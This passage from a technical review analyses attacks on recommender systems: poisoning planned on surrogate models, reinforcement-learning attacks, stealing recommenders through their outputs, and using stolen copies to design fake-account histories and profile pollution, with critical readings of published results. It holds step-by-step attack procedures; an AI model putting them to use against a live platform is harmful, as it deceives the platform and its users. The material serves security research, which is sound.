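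In 2020, Tang and colleagues made transfer the main subject of their experiments. They complained that earlier researchers had tested optimised attacks only on the model used to plan them, which was not quite fair to Fang and colleagues. The table gives fuller results from their Gowalla test, in which they planned the fake users on a matrix factorisation model. Each figure is the share of users whose top 50 recommendations included at least one of five target places.

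| Victim | Popular places, before | After | Unpopular places, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation (the surrogate) | 10.1% | 14.1% | 0.05% | 1.83% |
| Item autoencoder | 10.4% | 12.7% | 0.05% | 1.39% |
| NeuMF | 11.8% | 12.5% | 0.18% | 1.75% |
| Mult-VAE | 9.6% | 16.8% | 0.25% | 1.14% |
| Collaborative metric learning | 11.6% | 16.0% | 0.19% | 1.74% |
| Item-based neighbourhood | 15.0% | 25.5% | 0.69% | 1.94% |

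The item autoencoder and Mult-VAE are neural networks that compress interaction data and then reconstruct it. Collaborative metric learning scores an item by its distance from the user instead of by a dot product.

For popular places, the attack transferred better to a model unlike the surrogate than to one that resembled it. Users of the neighbourhood system, which has no embeddings, saw the biggest increase, while NeuMF, which includes a form of matrix factorisation, hardly changed. For unpopular places, the surrogate gained the most.

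Other comparisons do suggest that an attack works better when the model it was planned on resembles the victim. For both matrix factorisation and the item autoencoder, the most damaging attack was planned on the same model. Attacks planned on the autoencoder did well against Mult-VAE, which has a similar structure. Most attacks also lost much of their effect on the neighbourhood system, though the one in the table was the exception. How vulnerable the victim is to attacks in general also seems to matter.

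### Why attacks overfit their surrogate

An optimised attack adjusts its fake users to lower a loss calculated on one trained model, the surrogate. Some adjustments exploit patterns in the data that any good recommender would learn, such as an overlap between the audiences of two films. Others exploit accidental features of the surrogate, such as its random starting point or the length of its embeddings. Both kinds lower the loss, so the attacker can't tell them apart from the loss alone, but only the first kind helps against another model.

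This resembles overfitting, in which a model fits the quirks of its training data and then predicts new data badly. More precise planning may therefore not help. Compared with a cruder shortcut, Tang and colleagues' fuller calculation of how fake data affects training usually made attacks planned on matrix factorisation transfer better, but it usually did not improve those planned on the autoencoder.

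*Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) uses RevAdv, its name for Tang and colleagues' attack, to illustrate the problem. RevAdv raised the top-10 hit ratio by 32% on its matrix factorisation surrogate, but by only 16% to 22% on three other models. These percentages depend on each model's hit ratio before the attack. On 20-item lists, the contrastive system SimGCL had a larger percentage increase than the surrogate, but a smaller increase in percentage points.

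The proposed remedy is to plan against a slightly altered surrogate, chosen to be as unfavourable to the attacker as possible. Let x be the fake data, w* the numbers the surrogate learns from genuine and fake data together, and F the attacker's loss. An ordinary attack looks for the x that minimises F(w*). The new method, SharpAP, instead solves

minimise over x: max F(w* + Δ), subject to ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε

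where Δ is a small change to the surrogate's numbers and ε limits its size. The attack repeats four steps:

1. Train the surrogate on the genuine and fake data.
2. Find the direction in which a small change to the surrogate would hurt the attack most, and move the surrogate a distance ε that way.
3. Work out how to change the fake data to improve the attack on this altered surrogate.
4. Make the change, keep only the highest-scoring items for each fake user, and start again.

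For a small ε, the worst loss is approximately

F(w*) + ε · ‖∇F(w*)‖

where ‖∇F(w*)‖ measures how steeply the loss rises as the surrogate changes. Suppose one set of fake users gives a loss of 2.0 with a steepness of 10, and another gives 2.1 with a steepness of 1. An ordinary attack would choose the set with the loss of 2.0. With ε at 0.05, SharpAP compares 2.5 with 2.15 and chooses the other one, which is slightly worse on the surrogate but less sensitive to its exact numbers.

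SharpAP can be added to any gradient-based attack, and it increased RevAdv's planning time by only about 4%. The table shows its effect on MovieLens-1M, with 1% fake users and WRMF, a matrix factorisation model, as the surrogate. The figures are the share of users with at least one of five target films in their top 20 recommendations. BPR is matrix factorisation trained to rank the items people chose above those they didn't.

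| Victim | No attack | RevAdv | RevAdv with SharpAP | Gain over RevAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF (the surrogate) | 6.14% | 7.43% | 7.83% | 5% |
| BPR | 2.94% | 3.33% | 4.34% | 30% |
| LightGCN | 4.17% | 4.91% | 6.42% | 31% |
| SGL | 1.71% | 1.96% | 2.29% | 17% |
| SimGCL | 1.52% | 2.03% | 2.34% | 15% |

The paper highlights gains of 48% on BPR and 27% on WRMF over no attack, but the gains over RevAdv alone are 30% and 5%. The pattern still fits the theory, since every other model gained more than the surrogate. On BPR, the extra 30% is about 61 people, for an attacker with 60 fake accounts. The 5% gain on WRMF is no larger than the variation between runs.

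The improvement was smaller on the Amazon book data. For BPR it was 12%, or about eight more people out of 52,643, for an attacker with more than 500 accounts.

The mathematical argument for SharpAP is weaker than the experiments. It bounds the attacker's loss only if the victim's learned parameters lie within ε of the surrogate's, which seems unlikely even for two separately trained copies of one model. Rotating all the user and item embeddings in a matrix factorisation by the same angle can change the parameters greatly while leaving every dot product, and so every recommendation, the same. For models with different structures, it is unclear how to measure the distance at all. The method may work because it discourages fragile solutions.

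The same benchmark shows roughly how much less effective an attack is when the attacker doesn't know the algorithm. Against LightGCN, RevAdv reached 4.91% of users when planned on matrix factorisation and 5.32% when planned on LightGCN itself, compared with 4.17% with no attack. The wrong surrogate thus produced almost two-thirds of the increase that the right one did. SharpAP did slightly better when planned on matrix factorisation (6.42%) than on LightGCN (6.08%).

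I would not lean too hard on that reversal.

The two sets of tests give different no-attack figures for SimGCL, 1.5% and 2.4%. The choice of surrogate cannot explain the difference, because it has no effect without an attack. Either the set-ups differed or at least one figure is wrong.

### The outputs

None of these attackers looks at what the real system recommends. *PoisonRec* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2020) instead drops the surrogate and uses feedback from the recommender itself. It relies on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and gradually favours the actions that earn more. It treats the attack as a Markov decision process, a series of choices in which each one depends only on the current state. The program injects fake data, and the reward reflects how the recommender responds.

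A reinforcement learning attack learns from the victim itself, so it avoids overfitting to a surrogate. It also requires no knowledge of the victim's algorithm or settings. But *Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024), a review of the field, notes that these attacks need many trials and that their learning can be unstable.

Trial and error is slow on a live platform because the attacker has to wait for the platform to retrain its model after each trial and can't control when that happens. If a platform retrained once a day, 1,000 trials would take almost three years. The fake accounts from failed trials would also stay in the data unless the attacker removed them.

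*Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation* (2020) avoids live learning for similar reasons. Its attack, LOKI, also uses reinforcement learning, but it trains on a simulated recommender and relies on the attack transferring to the real one. LOKI estimates the effect of each fake record with an influence function, a formula that approximates how a trained model would change, so the simulator does not have to be retrained every time. This saves a lot of time, but the attack again depends on a surrogate and may overfit to it.

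The attacker also needs some way to see the results. *Towards Robust Recommendation* describes CopyAttack, a 2021 method that uses "spy users", accounts whose recommendations show whether the fake data is working. A few such accounts give only a rough signal. If the system recommends the target item to 1% of users and the spy users have typical tastes, about one in 100 spy accounts will get it on average, which is too few to tell a real improvement from luck.

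The recommender's outputs can be more useful to an attacker before the attack than after it. AlignPoison queries the existing model, so the attacker does not have to wait for retraining. These queries helped most when there were few fake histories. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes enough access to the recommender to make the queries. An attacker can also use that access to build a better surrogate. In *Reverse Attack*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2021) built a surrogate that estimates which items the hidden recommender treats as similar, and used it to plan attacks on the original.

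## Copying a recommender through its outputs

A surrogate used to plan poisoning, like the one in *Reverse Attack*, can be a rough approximation of the victim, but model extraction is meant to reproduce the victim's outputs as closely as possible. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues described this threat to online services that return a prediction for each request in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016).

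Some models are easy to copy. A logistic regression, which predicts a probability from d inputs, has d + 1 unknown parameters. If the service returns exact probabilities, each answer gives the attacker one linear equation in those parameters, so d + 1 well-chosen queries recover the model exactly. A recommender has far more parameters, and each answer reveals much less about them.

Let f be the victim, which takes a user's history x and returns a ranked list. The attacker chooses B histories and looks for the copy g that minimises

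Σ D( f(x_j), g(x_j) )

where the sum runs over the B histories and D measures how much two lists differ. B is the query budget. The copy does not have to contain the same numbers as the victim, only to behave like it.

### Recommending well and recommending the same things

Researchers judge a copy in two ways. Recall@K is the fraction of users whose real next item, which the researchers held back from training, appears in the model's top K. It measures whether the copy is a good recommender. Agreement measures whether it is a good copy:

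Agr@K = |V ∩ C| / K

Here V is the victim's top-K list for a given history and C is the copy's.

A victim might recommend ten films, including the user's next film. Another recommender that lists this film and nine different ones has the same recall for this user, but an agreement of only 0.1. Agr@K also ignores order, so a copy that reversed the victim's top ten would still score 1. Agr@1 is stricter because both models must rank the same item first.

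*Model Stealing Attack against Recommender System* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2023) aims for a copy whose recommendations agree with the victim's. An attacker needs this agreement to predict the victim's behaviour, whereas a rival company that wants a working recommender mainly needs recall.

### Copying without any real histories

*Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction* (Yue, He and colleagues, 2021) was the first paper to study model extraction against sequential recommenders. One difficulty, less serious for image or text models, is that a recommender usually returns a ranked list without scores. The list A, B, C shows that the victim model scored A above B, but not by how much.

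Second, the attacker has no obvious inputs to send. Someone copying an image classifier can use photographs from the internet, and for a text classifier they can use Wikipedia or even random words. But a recommender's inputs are histories made up of its own items. Histories from another site refer to different items, and platforms rarely publish their users' histories.

Yue and colleagues' solution is to let the recommender supply the histories. In their main tests, the attacker can choose any item in the catalogue and knows what type of model the victim is, but has no real histories or popularity figures. The attack works as follows:

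1. Pick a random item and submit it as a one-item history.
2. Record the top-100 list that the victim returns.
3. Pick an item from that list at random, favouring those near the top, and add it to the history.
4. Submit the longer history, and continue until it reaches a set length.
5. Start again with another random item until the budget runs out.
6. Train the copy on all the histories and lists.

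This works because the victim learned to predict the next item from real histories, so its lists contain plausible next choices. Repeatedly choosing from them produces histories that resemble the training data. The random choice in the third step adds variety. Favouring higher-ranked items worked about as well as giving every item on the list an equal chance.

The budget is larger than it sounds because Yue and colleagues count a whole history as one query, although the attacker reads a new list after every item. On MovieLens-1M, each generated history had 200 items, so 5,000 queries produced about a million lists of 100 films, and the full dataset has only about a million ratings. On the other two datasets, where histories had 50 items, the same budget produced about 250,000 lists.

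### The ranking loss on a three-item list

To train the copy, Yue and colleagues use a loss with two parts:

L = (1/(k−1)) · Σ max(0, s_(i+1) − s_i + λ₁) + (1/k) · Σ max(0, n_i − s_i + λ₂)

Here k is the length of the victim's list, and s_i is the copy's score for the item the victim ranked in place i. The first part penalises the copy unless each item outscores the next one by at least the margin λ₁. For the second part, the attacker draws k random items from the catalogue, with scores n₁ to n_k, and pairs each with an item on the list. This part penalises the copy unless each listed item outscores the random item paired with it by at least λ₂.

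Suppose the victim returns A, B, C, and the copy gives them scores of 2.0, 2.5 and 1.0. Their random partners score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.6. With the margins that Yue and colleagues used on the Steam data, λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 1.0, the calculation is:

- Order: B should trail A by 0.5 but leads by 0.5, which costs 1.0. C trails B by 1.5, which costs nothing. The average is 0.5.
- Membership: A and B lead their partners by more than 1.0. C leads by only 0.4, which costs 0.6. The average is 0.2.

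The total loss is 0.7. If training moves the three scores to 3.0, 2.4 and 1.8 and leaves the random items' scores unchanged, the loss falls to zero. Scores of 30, 20 and 10 would also give zero, so the copy learns the victim's order without learning its scores. The loss also penalizes a swap between places 99 and 100 as much as a swap between places 1 and 2, which a later method is designed to change.

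### What 5,000 histories achieved

Yue and colleagues copied three sequential recommenders. NARM uses a recurrent network, which reads a user's history one item at a time. SASRec and BERT4Rec are transformers, the type of network behind most language models. SASRec learns to predict the next item, while BERT4Rec learns to fill in missing items anywhere in the history. The data came from MovieLens-1M, the Steam games platform and Amazon beauty products.

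In the table, "random" means the attacker submitted histories of randomly chosen items, and "generated" means the method above. Each copy had the same design as its victim.

| Victim and data | Recall@10, victim | Recall@10, random | Recall@10, generated | Agr@10, random | Agr@10, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NARM, MovieLens | 0.820 | 0.809 | 0.812 | 0.605 | 0.747 |
| SASRec, MovieLens | 0.817 | 0.796 | 0.802 | 0.516 | 0.662 |
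| BERT4Rec, MovieLens | 0.806 | 0.794 | 0.791 | 0.488 | 0.593 |
| NARM, Steam | 0.848 | 0.849 | 0.806 | 0.642 | 0.722 |
| SASRec, Steam | 0.850 | 0.802 | 0.805 | 0.556 | 0.702 |
| BERT4Rec, Steam | 0.846 | 0.838 | 0.793 | 0.490 | 0.667 |
| NARM, Beauty | 0.518 | 0.477 | 0.380 | 0.511 | 0.425 |
| SASRec, Beauty | 0.494 | 0.459 | 0.505 | 0.213 | 0.357 |
| BERT4Rec, Beauty | 0.515 | 0.352 | 0.454 | 0.043 | 0.291 |

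On average, the copies kept about 95% of the victim's recall, and those trained on random histories did just as well as those trained on realistic generated ones. Yue and colleagues explain that even for a random history, the victim's response shows what it recommends after the last item. Generated histories did improve the copies' agreement with the victim, which averaged 0.574, compared with 0.452 for random histories.

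The recall figures also come from an easy test. To save time, Yue and colleagues ranked each user's next item against only 100 randomly sampled items instead of the whole catalogue. The Beauty data has 54,542 products, so an item that a model ranks about 5,000th overall would still be more likely than not to make the top ten of the sample. A copy could therefore be much less accurate than the victim at the very top of the full list with little effect on its recall.

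Agreement does not seem to have this problem, because Yue and colleagues probably compared lists drawn from the full catalogue. Two unrelated top-ten lists drawn from the same 101 items would share about 10% of their entries, but one of the random copies shared only 4.3% with its victim.

### Why sparse data make copying harder

Copies of the Beauty recommenders had an average agreement of only 0.358. Yue and colleagues attributed this to sparse data and tested the idea by raising the minimum number of interactions for users and products from five to eight, removing those with fewer. Agreement rose from 0.559 to 0.690 for NARM, from 0.651 to 0.791 for SASRec, and from 0.561 to 0.717 for BERT4Rec.

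The victim has little evidence about who might like a product with few interactions, so its ranking of that product may depend on chance details of training, which the copy has to learn case by case. The attacker also has fewer examples to learn from. A budget of 250,000 lists averages fewer than five per Beauty product, while a million lists averages almost 300 per MovieLens film.

The share of empty cells in the user-item table is a poor guide to how hard a recommender is to copy. Steam's table is 99.90% empty and MovieLens-1M's is 95.16% empty, yet the Steam copies agreed with their victim models slightly more, at 0.697 on average compared with 0.667. Both datasets have about 300 interactions per item, while Beauty has between six and seven. The filtering test does not separate the effect of interactions per item from that of catalogue size, because removing rare products also shrinks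 the catalogue.

### When the attacker has some data

Zhu and colleagues consider recommenders that identify each user by an ID and ignore the order of actions. Repeatedly extending a history makes less sense for these, so the attacker starts with some real data. They split each dataset into two halves with different users but many of the same items, and train the victim model on one half. The attacker has 10% of the victim's half and an auxiliary dataset from the other half, as a competitor with similar products might. The attacker can also request the victim's top-50 lists for the known users.

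The attack first trains an ordinary recommender on the auxiliary data to get an embedding for each item. It then trains the copy on the 10%, using a blend of two embeddings for every item:

q = α · q_copy + β · q_aux, with α + β = 1

A small neural network sets α and β separately for each user and item, so the copy can rely on the auxiliary data where it helps. Finally, the attack adjusts the copy to match both the items in the victim's lists and their order, using a loss much like Yue and colleagues'.

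The victims were BPR, LMF (logistic matrix factorisation, which estimates the probability that a user chooses an item) and NCF, the neural approach behind NeuMF. The table shows agreement on the recommendation lists. Every column includes the 10% of the victim's data.

| Victim and data | 10% only | With queries | With auxiliary data | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPR, MovieLens-1M | 0.499 | 0.511 | 0.628 | 0.651 |
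| NCF, MovieLens-1M | 0.363 | 0.363 | 0.440 | 0.441 |
| LMF, MovieLens-1M | 0.275 | 0.287 | 0.527 | 0.563 |
| BPR, Steam | 0.777 | 0.928 | 0.896 | 0.948 |
| NCF, Steam | 0.851 | 0.981 | 0.890 | 0.983 |
| LMF, Steam | 0.018 | 0.249 | 0.682 | 0.955 |

On MovieLens, most of the agreement came from the training data. Queries added almost nothing for NCF and at most four percentage points for the others. A copy made without queries is a recommender trained on similar data, not really an extraction, and it can still agree with the victim on more than 60% of a list. High agreement alone is therefore weak evidence that an attacker has learned much from the victim's outputs.

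Queries helped much more on Steam, where they raised agreement by up to 27 points. The copies there were nearly perfect, perhaps partly because the victim recommends the same popular games to most people, although Zhu and colleagues do not test this.

The attacker is also assumed to have a lot of data. If the attacker uses the whole auxiliary half, as seems to be the case in the main tests, the two sources together are slightly larger than the victim's training set. *Few-shot Model Extraction Attacks against Sequential Recommender Systems* (Zhang and Liu, 2024) assumes the attacker has less, at most 10% of the original data.

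Zhu and colleagues also tested Yue and colleagues' method on sequential recommenders, using far fewer queries than Yue and colleagues had. Against SASRec on MovieLens-1M, Zhu and colleagues' own attack, which also used real data, reached an agreement of 0.62. Yue and colleagues' method reached 0.06 with 20 times as many queries as that attack, and 0.49 with 25 times as many. Such a sudden jump looks more like unstable training than steady learning.

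### Better histories from fewer queries

Later researchers tried to improve the histories generated for data-free extraction. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) found in *Sim4Rec* that the histories from Yue and colleagues' method contain too many popular items and too much repetition. A recommender tends to suggest items that are already popular, and feeding its suggestions back in strengthens this tendency.

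Sim4Rec therefore changes how the attacker picks the next item from the list. It gives a weight of 1 to an item that has not yet appeared in the generated data, 1/2 to one that has appeared once, and 1/3 to one that has appeared twice. It uses a different formula for items that have appeared more often. It also halves an item's weight if the item is already in the current history.

The attack then uses these histories to train a generator, a small network that produces new ones. The generator earns a higher reward when the victim's and the copy's outputs differ on its histories, and the copy trains on those histories to match the victim. This directs the queries to cases the copy has not yet learned. The attack also mixes in older histories so that the copy does not forget what it learned from them.

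With 1,000 queried histories, Sim4Rec's copy of SASRec on MovieLens-1M reached an agreement of 0.723, compared with 0.502 for Yue and colleagues' method. For NARM, the gain was much smaller, from 0.689 to 0.710. On Beauty, agreement for the SASRec copy almost doubled, but only to 0.242.

Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see how much each contributed. Agreement fell by an average of 0.147 without the first stage, which corrects the histories and trains the generator on them, and by 0.065 without the competition. Starting from realistic histories thus seems to matter more than searching for difficult ones.

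### A language model as the shopper

*LLM4MEA* (Zhao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) replaces the random choice with a language model that acts as a customer. The model receives the titles of some past choices, a summary of the customer's tastes and the victim's latest list, and picks the next item. To keep the prompt short, the attack includes only the beginning and end of a long history. It also shuffles the list, because the language model tends to favour items near the top.

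The attack then adds random histories because a recommender shows only part of its catalogue. In a test on Beauty, Yue and colleagues' method found almost no new products after about 50 rounds. LLM4MEA adds enough random choices to cover 90% of the catalogue on average, which takes about 2.3 times as many choices as there are items, or about 126,000 for Beauty. If each history had 50 items, as in the earlier tests, about half of the 5,000 histories would be random.

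Agreement averaged 0.697 for LLM4MEA, 0.627 for purely random histories and 0.565 for Yue and colleagues' method across three victims and three datasets. The random histories gave higher agreement than Yue and colleagues' method for all three victims on Beauty. They also gave higher agreement than LLM4MEA for BERT4Rec on Beauty and on a dataset of Amazon video games.

The random part of LLM4MEA appears to matter more than the language model. Without the random part, average agreement was about 0.60, only three points higher than with Yue and colleagues' method. Adding it raised the average by another ten points. For NARM, it raised agreement from 0.400 to 0.639 on Beauty, but by less than four points on Steam, which has a smaller catalogue and far more interactions per item.

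Zhao and colleagues also compared LLM4MEA's copies with copies trained on a limited set of real histories. For NARM, LLM4MEA's copies agreed slightly more with the victim on all three datasets. For SASRec and BERT4Rec, the copies trained on real histories did better in every case, so real data are still useful, though an attacker may not need them.

The attack is cheap. For NARM on Beauty, the language model cost $7.69 and took less than two hours when it picked five items at a time, or about $38 when it picked one at a time. Zhao and colleagues also found that copies improved as the victim's lists grew from 10 to 200 items. Most of these experiments give the attacker 100 items per list, so a platform that shows only ten would be harder to copy.

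### Giving the top of the list more weight

The most recent of these methods changes the loss instead of the histories. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems*, turn the victim's list into a set of probabilities. The probability of the item in place j is proportional to

exp(α^(j−1) / τ)

They train the copy both to match these probabilities and to minimise Yue and colleagues' pairwise loss. With their settings, α = 0.97 and τ = 0.5, the first item on a 100-item list has about 6% more weight than the second and nearly seven times as much as the last.

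Their copies had the highest agreement for all nine combinations of victim and dataset, averaging 0.627, compared with 0.595 for an earlier variant of the ranking loss. They also compare the method with Yue and colleagues' attack, but several of the results they list for that attack are identical to those published in 2021, even though the victims' scores differ slightly from the 2021 scores. The comparison may therefore pair copies from 2021 with new victims.

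Zhang and colleagues motivate the formula with research showing that people pay most attention to the top of a list. Their own tests give little support to this explanation. A smaller α concentrates the weights more at the top, yet lowering it from 0.97 to 0.7 made the copies worse. At 0.7, items below about tenth place all have nearly the same weight, so the probabilities carry almost no information about their order. The method may work because its weights fall gradually, which preserves information about the whole list.

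### How far the results can be compared

The copies in these papers differ even when the victim, dataset and method have the same names. The table shows the agreement for SASRec with Yue and colleagues' method and with each paper's newer method.

| Source of results | Steam, Yue's method | Steam, new method | Beauty, Yue's method | Beauty, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | 0.702 | – | 0.357 | – |
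| *Sim4Rec* | 0.502 | 0.645 | 0.125 | 0.242 |
| *LLM4MEA* | 0.763 | 0.807 | 0.597 | 0.720 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.702 | 0.782 | 0.423 | 0.433 |

Sim4Rec's figures are lower partly because it had a fifth of the budget. Budget does not explain why Yue and colleagues' method reached 0.357 on Beauty in their own test and 0.597 in LLM4MEA's, since both tests used 5,000 histories. The SASRec victim in LLM4MEA was a weaker recommender, with a recall of 0.441 instead of 0.494, and may have been easier to imitate. Each paper's results support its claim to improve on the earlier method, but we cannot tell from the table which new method is best.

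### Choosing a design for the copy

An attacker may not know the victim model's design. LLM4MEA's copies agreed most with their victims when the designs matched, and Sim4Rec's results mostly show the same pattern. On MovieLens-1M, its copies of SASRec reached 0.723 when they also used SASRec and 0.644 when they used NARM.

Other results suggest that some designs copy almost any victim well. When the copy and victim had different designs in Yue and colleagues' tests, NARM copies averaged 0.597, SASRec copies 0.548 and BERT4Rec copies 0.471. The NARM average is slightly higher than the 0.574 for matching designs. Zhu and colleagues found that BPR made better copies than the other two models they tried. Matching the victim's design helps in some tests, but a design that learns easily from limited data may be a better choice.

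Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Free Model Extraction for Black-box Recommender Systems via Graph Convolutions*, compare designs for the copy and conclude that graph convolutions, the neighbour-mixing step used in LightGCN, work best. Their attack, DBGRME, pairs a graph-based copy with a generator of artificial interactions, so the attacker needs none of the victim's data. The copy's design is meant to stop it from overfitting to those interactions. Against LightGCN, DBGRME improved by 17.4% on Zhu and colleagues' attack that uses queries and partial data. A graph-based copy should suit a graph-based victim, so this result alone does not show that the design is best for copying other recommenders.

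### Which recommenders researchers have copied

There is more evidence on copying sequential recommenders than on copying any other type. Besides NARM, SASRec and BERT4Rec, Zhu and colleagues copied the sequential models GRU4Rec and STAMP. On MovieLens-1M, agreement was about 0.50 for GRU4Rec and 0.47 for STAMP. They also copied matrix factorisation and neural collaborative filtering models. DBGRME extended data-free copying to LightGCN.

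None of these papers reports results for the random-walk recommender that Fang and colleagues attacked, or for neighbourhood and association-rule systems. Copying these recommenders may be a different problem, because they compute recommendations directly from recorded behaviour. A copy would have to reconstruct something about that behaviour, such as which items occur together.

These tests also leave out generative recommenders. PUDA, the attack that edits item titles, did use a copy of a recommender built on a large language model, but only to plan promotion. An attacker who sees only the items that a system like TIGER recommends would not need to recover its semantic IDs, since a copy of any design could learn from the recommendation lists. It is not known how closely the copy would match the original, particularly for new items that the original can recommend from their descriptions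 alone.

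## Using a copied recommender to plan poisoning

A recommender outputs lists, but a copy also gives the attacker the scores behind each list and the gradients that show how those scores would change with a different history. Yue and colleagues used this information to attack the three sequential recommenders they had copied. The attacker first copies the victim from its outputs, without any real histories, then uses the copy to design fake histories, registers accounts that follow them, and waits for the platform to retrain its model.

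### Designing the fake histories

Each fake history alternates a target item with items that the copy considers unlikely to lead to it. The attack builds a history as follows:

1. Start with the target.
2. Add a random item as a placeholder.
3. Use the copy to work out how the placeholder's embedding would have to change to make the target a more likely next choice.
4. Find the ten items in the catalogue that least resemble this improved embedding, and replace the placeholder with one of them at random.
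5. Add the target again, and repeat from the second step until the history is long enough.

A fake history for a lipstick might therefore run: lipstick, beard oil, lipstick, nail drill, lipstick. The third step uses the copy's loss, ℓ = −log p, where p is the probability it gives the target after the history so far. If e is the placeholder's embedding, the improved one is

e′ = e − ε · sign(∂ℓ/∂e)

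with ε set to 1 in the experiments.

Choosing items that point away from the target is meant to teach the model to recommend the target even after unrelated items. The mathematics of training gives this idea some support. With the usual cross-entropy loss, an example in which the target comes next raises the target's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives the target. This factor is 0.8 when p is 0.2 and 0.999 when p is 0.001.

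By the same formula, the careful choice may not add much. In a catalogue of thousands of items, an unpopular target is unlikely after almost any item. Reducing its probability from 0.001 to 0.00001 raises the push only from 0.999 to 0.99999, so a random item would do nearly as well. Yue and colleagues report that their histories promoted the targets more than histories that alternated the targets with random items, but they do not say in the text by how much.

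### How much the targets gained

Yue and colleagues set the number of fake users at 1% of the number of real ones, which meant 60 accounts on MovieLens-1M, 3,345 on Steam and 402 on Beauty. They promoted 25 target items at once, picking one at random each time they needed a target for a fake user's history, and retrained the victim model once.

They measured success by NDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which is higher when the target ranks nearer the top of the list. For a single target, each user's score is 1/log₂(rank + 1) if the target is in the top ten and 0 otherwise, so first place scores 1, second 0.63 and tenth 0.29. These scores are then averaged over all users.

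On Beauty, the average score across the three victims rose from 0.066 to 0.240. A score of 0.240 could mean that the target came first for 24% of users or tenth for 83% of them. The table shows the results for each victim, the copy's agreement with that victim, and the results of profile pollution planned on the same copy. The scores combine separate results for the most popular 20% of items, the least popular 20% and the rest, weighted by each group's share of the catalogue. Averages calculated this way are within about 0.002 of those that Yue and colleagues give.

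| Victim and data | Agr@10 of the copy | NDCG@10, no attack | After poisoning | After pollution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NARM, MovieLens | 0.747 | 0.064 | 0.076 | 0.879 |
| SASRec, MovieLens | 0.662 | 0.065 | 0.117 | 0.874 |
| BERT4Rec, MovieLens | 0.593 | 0.064 | 0.075 | 0.886 |
| NARM, Steam | 0.722 | 0.070 | 0.086 | 0.378 |
| SASRec, Steam | 0.702 | 0.073 | 0.084 | 0.532 |
| BERT4Rec, Steam | 0.667 | 0.068 | 0.074 | 0.234 |
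| NARM, Beauty | 0.425 | 0.066 | 0.232 | 0.194 |
| SASRec, Beauty | 0.357 | 0.069 | 0.328 | 0.610 |
| BERT4Rec, Beauty | 0.291 | 0.069 | 0.161 | 0.169 |

Poisoning had a large effect only on Beauty. On MovieLens the average rose from 0.064 to 0.089, with most of the gain in SASRec, and on Steam it rose from 0.070 to 0.081.

Part of the difference may come from how often the fake users chose each target. If their histories were as long as the ones used to make the copies, each Beauty target would have gained about 400 interactions, roughly 60 times the average for a product. Each MovieLens target would have gained about 240, fewer than an average film already has. But Steam does not fit this explanation, because its targets hardly moved even though each would have gained about 3,300 interactions, ten times the average for a game.

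The scores are also a poor measure of how many people would have seen a target, because they appear to come from the same easy test as the copies' recall, with only 100 randomly sampled competitors. Before any attack, popular Beauty products scored about 0.26, which is implausibly high for typical popular products competing with 54,541 others for ten places. A target in a randomly ordered list of 101 items would score 0.045 on average. The rise to 0.240 is therefore not comparable with the hit ratios in most other poisoning studies.

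Yue and colleagues conclude that poisoning helps less popular items most. Across all three datasets, the score rose by 31% for popular items, by more than 300% for the middle group and by more than 1,000% for unpopular items. But the absolute gain was largest for popular items, at 0.080, compared with 0.074 for the middle group and 0.044 for unpopular items. Most of the percentage growth came from the Beauty dataset. On the other two, the middle group gained about 64%.

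### Profile pollution with the same copy

Yue and colleagues also used their copies for profile pollution, adding items to the end of real users' histories. They assumed the attacker gets access to those histories through malware. The planning is similar, but the attacker looks for items that resemble the improved embedding, tries ten candidates on the copy, and keeps the one that gives the target the highest score.

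Pollution was far more effective on MovieLens, where ten added films raised the average score from 0.064 to 0.880. With two added items, the average reached 0.381 on Steam and 0.324 on Beauty. However, poisoning did slightly better against NARM on Beauty.

Despite these results, pollution may not be the more dangerous attack. Yue and colleagues polluted every user's history, so promoting one target on Beauty required access to 40,226 accounts. The poisoner needed 402 accounts and divided their effect among 25 targets. Pollution also barely helped unpopular items on Steam, where their score stayed at zero in BERT4Rec and reached only 0.017 in NARM.

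The quality of the copy affected how well the pollution attack worked. Yue and colleagues repeated the attack using the victim itself as a perfect copy. For NARM, planning on the extracted copy was 94.8% as effective as planning on the victim on MovieLens, 66.2% on Steam and 55.6% on Beauty. Agreement between copy and victim does not fully explain the differences, since it was almost as high on Steam as on MovieLens. On MovieLens the attack had ten items to work with, and its scores were already close to the maximum of 1, which left less room for a better copy to help.

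### Choosing items that look natural

Histories designed with gradients can look strange. If the target is a pair of running headphones, the best item according to the gradient might be a smart speaker, which a runner has no particular reason to buy. The 2026 framework by Zhang and colleagues, which trains its copy to give more weight to the top of the victim's list, tries to avoid such choices. It scores each candidate item j for a target t by

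S(j) = w_g · (gradient match of j) + w_s · (how often j occurs with t)

where the two weights add up to 1. The candidates are items that often occur with the target and items that the gradient favours. As in the earlier attack, the copy then tests the best candidates and keeps the one that raises the target most.

The framework combines extraction and attack, but the paper reports results only for profile pollution. It calls the method "data poisoning" in places and lists numbers of poisoned users, but gives no results for a victim model retrained on fake accounts.

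The attack improved only slightly on earlier pollution attacks, by about 2.4% over the strongest one on MovieLens. In a test on BERT4Rec, the better copy raised the attack's success rate from 0.817 to 0.837, while the natural-looking choices alone raised it only to 0.8187. With both, the rate for NARM was 0.8996. The paper also gives rates of 0.93 to 0.98 for "black-box" attacks. It seems to follow Yue and colleagues' labels, in which case these attacks were planned on the victim itself, which a real attacker could not do.

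The only evidence that the histories look natural is one example, and they were not tested against a detector. In that example, the user mostly watched films from the 1990s, and the target film was *Montana*. The older method added it three times among westerns and films from the 1930s. The new method added it twice, repeated two other films, and included a children's jungle adventure and a horror sequel. The new history is perhaps less conspicuous, but it still looks unusual.

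The framework also requires data on which items occur together, which it takes from historical logs, even though its attacker is assumed to have no access to the training data. Public information such as product categories might serve instead, but the paper does not show how well that would work.

### Does poisoning depend on extraction?

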